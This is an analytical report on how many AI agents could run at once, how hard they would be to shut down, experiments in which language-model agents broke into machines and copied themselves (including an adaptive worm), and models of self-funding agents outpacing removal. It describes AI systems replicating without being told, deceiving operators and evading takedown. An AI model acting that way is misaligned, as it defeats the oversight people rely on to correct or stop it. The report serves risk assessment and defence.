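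Estimates of the number of human-equivalent workers are based on how much work AI could do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would use about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same job. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million, and only for tasks that AI can already do.

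*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide. Epoch AI's estimate covers only one company, so the two agree less than they seem to.

### A ceiling from hardware

None of these figures shows how many agents could run at once if people wanted as many as possible. Hardware puts a limit on that:

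instances at once = AI chips in service × share used for agents × instances per chip

AI chips vary in power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each can do per second. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installation takes months, so probably only 12 to 16 million were in service by then.

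Nobody publishes the share of AI compute used for agents. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the rest of the industry did the same, and if agents took half of the serving capacity, which is a guess, agents would use about a quarter of the industry's compute.

The number of instances a chip can run depends heavily on context, the amount of text each instance has to keep in view. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model, running on the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Together, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with a context of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. The calculation assumes that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second, so the chips could run at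 most about 570 million, 170 million and 14 million instances respectively, or roughly 168, 50 and 4 per chip.

Measurements support the middle figure. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a test that replays real coding sessions on a system and adds more until the agents become too slow. The average request has a context of about 27,000 tokens. Nvidia's published results, reported by Wccftech, show 57.5 agents per GB300 chip. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on eight B300 chips, or 48 per chip, and 196 on eight older B200 chips, or about 25 per chip.

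The recent Nvidia chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute, so each is equivalent to roughly 2.4 H100s. If all 16 million H100-equivalents in service were as good at running agents as these chips, they would equal 6.8 million of the recent chips. If a quarter of that capacity were used for agents, with 50 instances per chip, 85 million agents could run at once. The table shows how this result changes when one input is varied at a time.

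| Assumption | Agents running at once |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 85 million |
| 12 million H100-equivalents in service instead of 16 million | 64 million |
| A tenth of compute goes to agents | 34 million |
| All compute goes to agents | 340 million |
| Short context (8,000 tokens) | 286 million |
| Long context (128,000 tokens) | 7 million |
| Every chip performs like Nvidia's older H200 | 6 million |

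Uncertainty about the number of chips matters far less than uncertainty about what each chip can do. The long-context row is probably too low because Epoch AI treated every request as new. An agent in the middle of a job mostly rereads the same text, and the hardware can store its earlier work on that text. The sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed had a median context of 88,000 tokens, and dozens still fit on each chip. The H200 row is probably too low as well. Its figure of 1.4 agents per chip comes from a set-up that Artificial Analysis built itself, whereas Nvidia tuned the set-up for its newer chips. But the starting case errs on the high side by treating every older chip as if it were new.

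All these figures assume a very large model. Smaller models would allow many more instances, and they can also run on gaming cards and laptops, which the chip count leaves out.

The ceiling is also rising fast. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Its more recent *AI chips* estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At those rates the starting case reaches 290 to 390 million by the end of 2026 and passes eight billion, about the number of people alive, between late 2028 and late 2029. Growth at this pace depends on spending that is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch AI warns that spending is not guaranteed to keep growing after 2026. Better chips could bring the date forward. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that the company's next generation will deliver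 up to 30 times the output per megawatt, though outside testers had not yet reviewed that result.

The number of AI agents running at once could plausibly exceed the number of people within a few years. Agents of the kind IDC counts, which work for two minutes a day, could outnumber people much sooner.

### Karnofsky's estimate from 2022

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, by outnumbering and out-resourcing them. He assumed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he used estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate how many copies the training hardware could run afterwards. He arrived at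 several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earned any money to rent more hardware.

The world's chips could already run 85 million agents, which is not far below Karnofsky's figure and comes a decade ahead of his date. But each copy in his estimate could do everything a person can do at a computer, which current agents can't. His estimate also counted only the copies that one developer's training hardware could run.

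In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reasons in the same way but expects only millions of instances from one training cluster by about 2027. He thinks each would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A few million such instances would do as much work as tens or hundreds of millions at human speed, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

Karnofsky concluded that "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." His own appendix makes the number look less decisive, because the AIs in its scenario are already numerous but still run on servers that others control. He concedes that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need property that was safe from shutdown, perhaps servers that human allies had rented for them.

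### What makes a population hard to stop

For a recall, the smallest number of parties who could together stop nearly all the copies is a better measure than the total number of copies. The populations in this table are invented.

| Population | Instances | Parties needed to stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One company's assistant, in its own data centres | 1 billion | 1 |
| Agents on a million laptops, all calling one company's closed model | 1 million | 1 |
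| Copies of an open-weight model, split evenly between three cloud companies | 10,000 | 3 |
| Copies of an open-weight model on servers with 10,000 different owners | 10,000 | 9,900 |

People usually run OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on their own computers, but Axios explains that it works by calling bigger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. The company behind a closed model could therefore cut off every agent that depends on it, even if those agents run on many separate computers. If the model has open weights, as DeepSeek's do, users can switch to another company that hosts it.

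Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It also found that more and more compute sits in huge single sites, and that the size of the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States. A few companies and the US government could therefore stop most of the world's AI agents, if they were willing to stop the legitimate ones too.

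Stopping only the unwanted agents is harder, because a compute owner often doesn't know what its customers are running. The five leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute in 2025, so much of it ran other people's work. The 29% of compute that the five big owners don't hold is still nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, far more than a dangerous population of agents would need.

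Copies spread across separate servers need far more chips, though. A chip can run 50 instances only because they share the work of reading the model's weights from memory. In Epoch AI's simplified model, the output of a 72-chip rack keeps rising until about 870 users share it. A copy alone on its own server can't share that work, and the server still has to hold the whole model. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, doesn't fit on a single eight-chip B200 server, according to Quilici and colleagues, so ten thousand copies on separate hosts would need more than 80,000 such chips. At 50 instances per chip, a data centre could run ten thousand instances of a smaller model like Kimi K2.6 on about 200 chips.

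The power that agents need makes a population that is both enormous and well hidden much less likely than forecasts of a billion agents suggest. At the efficiency Nvidia reports, 61,400 agents per megawatt, a billion agents would draw about 16 gigawatts for the chips alone. Data centres typically use about twice what their chips do, so the total would be over 30 gigawatts, some 17 times all of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and impossible to miss. A few thousand copies of a modest model would be much easier to hide, and modest models keep getting better. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

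A recall would also depend on how many different models the agents run on. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a few models in a million copies, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He was worried about power, but having few models also helps defenders, because copies of one model share weaknesses and a method that detects or disables one copy should work on most of the others. Defenders would need many such methods for a population built from many models, though those agents might have more trouble acting as a group.

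An agent's speed matters because defenders need time to respond. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second without stopping produces about 3 million a day, which by Epoch AI's measure is more than twelve times what a person thinks in a working day. If a hosting company takes a week to answer a complaint, the agent gets the equivalent of about four months of one person's working days to prepare, although its tokens may be worth less than a person's. Running agents faster means running fewer of them on the same chips, so an owner who wanted to evade removal might well choose fewer, faster agents.

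Coordination can make up for small numbers. If ten thousand copies of an agent tell each other which hosts are searching for them, defenders can't surprise the rest after the first attempt to remove some. But this communication also creates traffic that defenders can trace, and agents that stay silent to avoid being traced have to act without each other's help.

### When numbers do matter

The number of agents still matters even when every agent has a known owner, because people can't check what so many agents do. Epoch AI estimates that Google's models alone write around 130 million tokens a second, many of them in search summaries. Reading all of it as fast as people think would take about 47 million people working full time. Reviewers therefore have to rely on samples or on other AI systems, and either can miss an agent that has started doing something other than its task.

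A large population of legitimate agents also makes rogue agents harder to find. Suppose 10,000 rogues run among 85 million ordinary agents, and a detector catches every rogue but wrongly flags one ordinary agent in a thousand. It flags 95,000 agents, about nine in ten of them harmless. With the same 10,000 rogues among only a million ordinary agents, it flags 11,000, about nine in ten of them rogue. This seems the best reason to care about forecasts of a billion agents, even for someone who thinks vendors could switch them all off.

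Shutting down everything the detector flagged would also interrupt 85,000 agents that people were using, and such mistakes do more harm as people come to rely on agents. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, who fears that governments will recognise the danger too late, when "the economic value will be such that you can't stop it".

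A great many agents might also act together. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people who weren't fighting quickly start once they see a chance of success. Millions of agents could behave well in ordinary use and then turn on their operators at once. Their number would then matter a great deal, because it would determine how many businesses, networks and machines were affected in the first hour.

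The company running the agents could still cut the power, but only if it knew something was wrong. Karnofsky suggests that agents might exploit security holes in the company's own servers to make it look as if they were still working for it. The deception might go unnoticed for longer if the company relied on its agents to monitor its systems.

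## Can AI systems copy themselves onto other machines?

A company that discovers such a deception can still stop the agents while they run only on its own servers, but not once copies run on machines it doesn't control. Agents could reach such machines through autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on new hosts without human help. In 2024, researchers got agents to copy themselves within a single computer. By June 2026, a worm driven by a language model was spreading through a test network of 33 machines. In each experiment, though, the researchers removed some obstacle that an agent would meet outside the laboratory.

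### What replication takes

An agent needs four abilities to replicate. It has to obtain its own weights, or those of another model that can carry on in its place. It has to rent or break into a host machine. It has to start a working copy there, using software compatible with the machine's chips and operating system. Finally, it has to make sure the copy survives restarts, updates and the owner's attempts to remove it.

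Getting the weights is hard only for an agent built on a closed model, and none of the experiments below tested an agent against a real developer's defences.

Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often an agent completes the whole chain. An agent that succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time, if it gets one try at each. At 95% per step, it completes them 81% of the time. This is one reason a model can look competent at every step and still fail to replicate, and why its success rate can then rise suddenly.

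### Copying without breaking in

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all listed replication without human help among the gravest risks in their safety policies. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, could already do it. They gave each model scaffolding (software that let it run commands), told it to copy itself, and counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in half of its trials and Qwen in 90%. OpenAI and Google had recently tested their own models and concluded that they were far from being able to do this. Differences in scaffolding probably explain part of the gap, since scaffolding can affect results as much as the model does.

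In March 2025 the Fudan team tested 32 AI systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. One had only 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and could run on a personal computer. The researchers also reported that in some cases a system copied itself without being explicitly told to.

These systems already had their own files and a machine able to run them, so the studies mostly tested whether a model could start a second copy. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. The AI systems changed their approach when they hit errors, which those viruses can't do, but they didn't have to get past anyone's security.

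RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the component skills of replication separately. Seven leading models did well at obtaining compute, for example by finding their way around a cloud provider's website. They struggled to set up copies on that compute and to keep their access to it. One of the harder tasks, recursive replication, requires an agent to put a copy of itself on another machine, and that copy must be able to do the same.

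AISI cautioned that a model could pass every component task and still be unable to replicate itself from start to finish. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that two leading models had passed more than 60% of its replication tests, but AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

### Breaking in and planting a model

Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the shutdown tests, tested the steps together in May 2026. An agent had to break into another computer, install the necessary software, transfer a model's weights and launch a copy, which then attacked the next target. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%.

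An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* was struck mainly by how quickly the models improved. In twelve months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

Claude's 81% came from installing an open-weight model rather than copying itself, because its own weights were on Anthropic's servers. The result shows that Claude is good at installing another model on someone else's computer, but any further spread would depend on the skills of that weaker model. Qwen's 33% is lower but more relevant to recall, because Qwen did copy its own weights.

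Palisade also made the job easier in several ways, according to the website Live in the Future. Each target ran a web application with a flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed. The agents were instructed to replicate, and nobody reviewed their commands. The targets had graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, so the agents didn't have to search for suitable hardware.

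### A worm that plans its own attacks

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks rely on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each target. The team, led from the University of Toronto, used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single high-end GPU, and didn't retrain it.

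The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and smart devices and ran many versions of Linux and Windows. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others and ran for seven days without human help. On average over 15 runs, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling about every day and a half.

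The worm copied itself to about 88% of the machines it controlled, so breaking in was harder than copying. Individual attempts to break in often failed. Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success to its many copies, which kept retrying difficult targets until an attack succeeded.

Only some of the infected machines needed a GPU. The worm installed the language model on machines that had one and just the agent software on the rest. Those machines sent their queries to an infected machine running the model, and switched to another if it went down. The worm therefore didn't depend on any single machine, and surviving copies could reinfect a machine after it was cleaned.

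Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work because they lose track of long tasks, write faulty code and know less about security than larger models. Guan and colleagues compensated with scaffolding that split the attack into stages, kept notes and supplied technical information when the model needed it. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, by reading published warnings about them. A test of a small model with basic scaffolding can therefore badly underestimate what the same model could do with better scaffolding.

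The conditions still favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, while in a real company the vulnerable machines would be scattered among well-protected ones. No software or person actively defended the network. At the start, the worm's AI model also ran on GPU machines outside the network, which stood in for victims it had already infected. But the researchers limited the worm too, by giving it no means of hiding or making itself hard to remove. It still rewrote its own code several times to get around local security controls. The barriers the team relied on to contain it were outside the virtual machines, where it couldn't reach them.

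### Anthropic's tests on household devices

The Toronto worm needed at least a few machines with expensive GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which came out on October 12, 2026, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examine whether an AI could copy itself without such hardware. They focus on internet-of-things devices, which are everyday gadgets with an internet connection, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. These computers are weak, but there are a great many of them and their owners seldom think about their security.

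To find out whether such hardware could run a useful model, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) gives the price as about $55 each. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, so the researchers split the model across the boxes. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day, which is a seventh of what a person thinks in a working day by Epoch AI's measure. People split and installed the model, so the experiment tested the hardware and not whether a model could copy itself.

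*Claude团队又搞事*, an account on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a separate installation test in which a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, tried to get another, Llama 3.1-8B, running on nine kinds of hardware, including a hobbyist's circuit board, a Mac and a gaming PC. It succeeded on eight.

The researchers also let notes on errors and attempted fixes carry over from each attempt to the next. Qwen's success rate on unfamiliar devices rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without retraining. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help, because Qwen couldn't formulate useful questions. The notes also matter to the argument about natural selection, because exact copies of a model vary too little for selection to have much effect, but copies that inherit different notes would begin to differ.

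To test all the steps together, the researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices, cut them off from the outside world and planted a worm on one. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself across and get a language model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman report that stronger models can also do this. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

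As in Palisade's test, the successful model installed a different model on each machine. GLM-5.2 is much too large for a TV box, and it installed Llama 3.1-8B instead. If someone had then cut off the worm's access to GLM-5.2, its remaining copies would have had to rely on a model in the size range that failed the test.

| Experiment | Did the agent have to break in? | Model running on the new host | Result |
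|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, March 2025 | No | Its own | 11 of 32 systems replicated |
| Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, through a planted flaw | A different, open-weight model | 81% of attempts |
| Palisade, Qwen 3.6-27B | Yes, through a planted flaw | Its own | 33% of attempts |
| Guan and colleagues | Yes, through many kinds of planted flaw | Its own, on hosts with a suitable GPU | 20.4 of 33 hosts on average |
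| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | Barely, since the machines required no login | A smaller, open-weight model | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet controlled more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers calculated that this many devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of a model. Together the copies would write 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100 chips. At the speed measured on the TV boxes, the total would be nearer 52,000 tokens a second. The world already has millions of chips like the H100, so even an enormous worm outbreak would add almost nothing to its supply of AI labour.

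Such a worm is worrying because it would be difficult to remove. Zhou and Freeman point out that it would have no central point to shut off. They expect it to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one infected device would become two million in about nine weeks. Their experiments didn't include removal, so they don't show how much it would change this growth.

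### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Worms that carry their own small model might be possible soon afterwards. In early December the forecast was still unresolved. To confirm it, a model with no more than 30 billion parameters would have to pass the same simplified test. Passing would still be some way from spreading among real devices.

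The forecast is less bold than it sounds. In May, Qwen 3.6-27B, which is within that size limit, broke into another machine and copied itself there in a third of Palisade's attempts. A month later, the Toronto worm ran on a single-GPU model. Small models could therefore already complete the chain on good hardware, though the Toronto model had scaffolding made for the purpose. They hadn't completed it on weak and unfamiliar devices.

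Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai, can build a working attack on its own from start to finish. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. But GLM-5.3 came out before the forecast and isn't a small model, so it is weak evidence about when small ones will catch up. Still, anyone building a worm who had the hardware to run GLM-5.3 could use a much better attacker than the small models in Palisade's and Toronto's experiments.

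Passing the test also wouldn't solve the problem of speed. At 0.39 tokens a second, a job that took 100,000 tokens would occupy 15 TV boxes for three days. Models that fit on one cheap device are much less reliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a model with one billion parameters on a small home computer and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One evening's informal experiment is weak evidence, but a worm would need its model to get many steps right in a row on a similar machine.

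### What the critics object to

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment in Anthropic's study was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't support the study's title. The researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the tests left out some security steps.

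Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," and notes that they treat their results as an upper bound because of the missing login. Kurtzer is right that Anthropic didn't demonstrate a worm that could spread in the wild. But his objections apply less to the Toronto experiment, in which the worm had to break in, launched its own copies and ran them on its own model.

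Security specialists had already complained after Palisade's study that the targets were too easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes one of them, Jamieson O'Reilly, comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". The Toronto team partly addressed this complaint by using many kinds of flaw and leaving the worm to find them, but every machine was vulnerable, so the worm spent no time on secure ones. If only one machine in twenty had been vulnerable, the same worm would have spent most of the week failing. O'Reilly's criticism still holds for well-run companies and cloud providers. It is weaker for household gadgets, because Kimwolf's operators had already broken into two million of them.

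Apart from those few Fudan cases, the agents that replicated also had instructions to do so. This seriously weakens the results as evidence that commercial agents will escape and copy themselves on their own. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's testing environment made no attempt to copy their weights. But the objection doesn't apply to deliberate release, because anyone who releases a worm on purpose will give it the same instruction the researchers did.

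Critics quoted by Live Science add that model files are huge, that moving them creates noticeable traffic, and that running them takes a lot of resources. This objection is strong for the largest models, which few machines could store and even fewer could run, but weaker for small ones. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. The Toronto worm also avoided many of the transfers by copying its model only to machines with a suitable GPU.

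TV boxes stream films all day, so 华尔街见闻 seems too confident in suggesting that an internet provider would immediately spot one moving several gigabytes. A box that sends out gigabytes is much more unusual than one that receives them, though, and an owner might notice that the television had become very slow. Someone has to be monitoring the traffic for it to reveal a worm, and nobody was in these experiments.

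Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat "less novel than it seems". Botnets of hijacked gadgets already exist, and Kimwolf grew enormous without a language model on every device. According to Zhou and Freeman, AI would add the ability to figure out unfamiliar devices. Whoever writes an ordinary worm has to prepare for each kind of device in advance, so a worm that could do this for itself could spread to many more devices.

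The later experiments did least to address the complaint that there were no defenders. In the test by Guan and colleagues, the victim kept ordinary logs but did not act on them, and the worm did not try to hide. A real outbreak would involve both defence and concealment, and it is hard to tell from these tests which would prevail. Staying on a host was also one of the weakest skills AISI found in 2025, and nobody in Toronto tried to remove the worm during its seven-day run. The average of 20.4 machines therefore measures how far a worm can spread when nobody interferes.

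## Could self-funding agents multiply faster than they are removed?

Unlike the Toronto worm, an agent that rents its hosts in the real world has to pay for them and stay ahead of defenders. Qu and colleagues reduce the problem to two conditions: the agent's expected revenue has to cover its costs, and new copies have to start faster than defenders take old ones down.

### Four levels of independence

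Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates resources to keep itself running, and that plans, decides and acts online without needing people to stay involved. They describe four levels of independence, each adding an ability to the one before.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and compute | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
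| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | The hosting company closes the account it runs on |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new hosts and move its keys, memory and instructions there | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own tools and strategies, test the changes and undo bad ones | Defenders win the same race against an agent that adapts to them |

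An agent reaches level 2 when it meets the revenue condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. Its costs over the same period are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. If an agent completes one job in six, each fee has to cover the cost of six attempts.

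Level 3 requires the growth condition, which is that new copies start at a higher rate than defenders remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). Qu and colleagues don't develop this condition further, but biologists have long studied this kind of problem using birth-death processes, and the standard results apply here.

### The race between copying and removal

Suppose each running copy starts an average of 0.20 new copies a day, and defenders remove 15% of the running copies a day. On average, a copy then makes a new one every five days and lasts a little under seven days, so it makes about 1.33 copies before defenders remove it. The population grows by about 5% a day on average and doubles in about 14 days.

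Growth on average doesn't guarantee survival, because defenders may find the founder before it has copied itself. Let λ be the copying rate, μ the removal rate, and q the probability that a line from one founder eventually dies out. The next event in the founder's life is either its removal, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or a new copy, with probability λ/(λ + μ). If it makes a copy, there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability q². So:

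q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ, and the smaller one is the probability that a line dies out. With these rates it is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. A release of a single copy would therefore fail three times out of four, even though copying is faster than removal. If someone released ten copies that defenders had to find separately, the probability that all ten lines would die out is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06.

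The table keeps the copying rate at 0.20 and varies the removal rate.

| Removals per copy per day | Line from one founder dies out | Lines from ten founders all die out | Average population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | about 1 in a million | doubles every 5 days |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.1% | doubles every 7 days |
| 0.15 | 75% | 6% | doubles every 14 days |
| 0.19 | 95% | 60% | doubles every 69 days |
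| 0.21 | 100% | 100% | halves every 69 days |
| 0.40 | 100% | 100% | halves every 3.5 days |

These rates are invented, since nobody has measured either one for AI agents in the wild. But the model shows that defenders could learn little from a few early successes. At 0.15 removals a day, three successive releases of one agent each would all die out 42% of the time, and defenders might wrongly conclude that they had the problem under control.

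Extinction is certain once removal is faster than copying, but it can take a long time if the margin is small. At 0.21 removals per agent per day, a population of 10,000 would typically last almost two years. At 0.40, it would be gone in about six weeks. If people kept releasing one new agent every ten days, the population would average ten copies at the lower removal rate and half a copy at the higher one.

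The model also treats extinction as permanent, which it may not be. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent on a blockchain can fail only by running out of money. It then freezes, and anyone can revive it by adding more, even decades later. Defenders who counted only running copies would miss the frozen ones.

### A ceiling on hosts

The population can't keep doubling every two weeks, because it would run out of machines. The simplest way to model this limit is to let the copying rate fall as suitable hosts fill up, so that it becomes λ × (1 − N/H), where N is the number of copies and H is the number of suitable hosts. The population then levels off at H × (1 − μ/λ). With the original rates, that is a quarter of the hosts, or about 10,000 copies if there were 40,000 suitable hosts. If defenders raised the removal rate to 0.18, the number would fall to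 4,000.

A ceiling on the number of agents therefore limits the damage but doesn't end the outbreak. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, includes such a ceiling. People release agents with start-up money, about 100,000 are running by November 2026, and growth continues towards "saturation", where bottlenecks slow it down. No such population had been reported by the end of that month, though the scenario was meant to start discussion.

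Reducing the number of suitable hosts affects worms and agents that rent servers very differently. Suppose a worm probes machines at random and owners fix half of the vulnerable ones. Half of the probes that would have worked now fail, so the copying rate drops from 0.20 to 0.10, below the removal rate, and the worm dies out. An agent that rents servers instead looks for a company that will take its money, so if half of the companies turn it away, it can go to the others. The population's ceiling would be half as high, but the population would survive.

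### Removing many copies at once

So far defenders have had to find the copies one by one. But copies share weaknesses if they run the same model, use the same flawed software or get their money from the same source. Qu and colleagues note that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, usually a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token people buy as a joke or a gamble.

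At 5% growth a day, a population grows about 20-fold in 60 days. If defenders find a shared weakness every 60 days and use it to remove 95% of the copies, the population stays level. If the population instead consists of five equally common types that share no weaknesses, each discovery removes 95% of one type, or 19% of all copies, and the population still grows 16-fold over the 60 days. To hold it level, defenders would need a separate discovery for each type every 60 days.

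A purge is also more likely to succeed if it happens early. If defenders remove 95% of a population of 20, one copy is left, and its line has a 75% chance of dying out. If they wait until there are 2,000 copies, removing 95% leaves 100, and the chance that all their lines die out is practically zero.

How agents handle money could create another shared weakness. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. All copies share one wallet with the developer, each copy keeps its own wallet and pays the developer a kind of tax, or each copy keeps everything it earns. They expect the first two to appear earlier because developers profit from them. A shared wallet would help defenders, because anyone who could empty or freeze it would cut off every copy's income at once.

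### What removal adds to an agent's bills

The revenue and growth conditions are not independent for an agent that rents its hosts, because it has to pay for new copies out of its profits. Suppose each copy earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and that starting another copy costs S dollars for deposits, set-up and a small reserve. Each copy can then pay for at most (r − c)/S new copies a day. For this to exceed the removal rate μ, the agent must meet a stricter condition:

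r > c + μS

An agent that only breaks even can keep itself running but can't replace copies that defenders remove. Qu and colleagues cite a reported operating cost of about a dollar an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5, or $24 a day. If a new copy costs $100 to start (an invented figure) and defenders remove 15% of the copies each day, each copy has to earn at least $39 a day to keep their number from falling.

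For comparison, Qu and colleagues mention an AI agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its creator's LinkedIn post. That is about $29 a day. If that agent also cost $24 a day to run, it would be self-funding, but it could afford a new copy only every 22 days. Defenders who took three weeks to find the average copy would still remove copies faster than they multiplied.

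This condition doesn't apply to a worm running on stolen hardware, because it pays nothing for its hosts, but most of those machines are too weak to run a good model.

### What agents earn today

The best evidence on whether agents could earn a living from freelance work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which covers 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score in mid-2026, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

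Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* gives a median project value of $200 and an average of $633. If agents were paid only for acceptable work, Fable 5 would earn about $100 per attempt at the average price, and Opus 4.8 would earn about $53. Their budgets were $150 and $50 per project. If they spent the full amounts, Fable 5 would lose about $50 per attempt, while Opus 4.8 would roughly break even despite succeeding half as often. At the median price, both would lose money.

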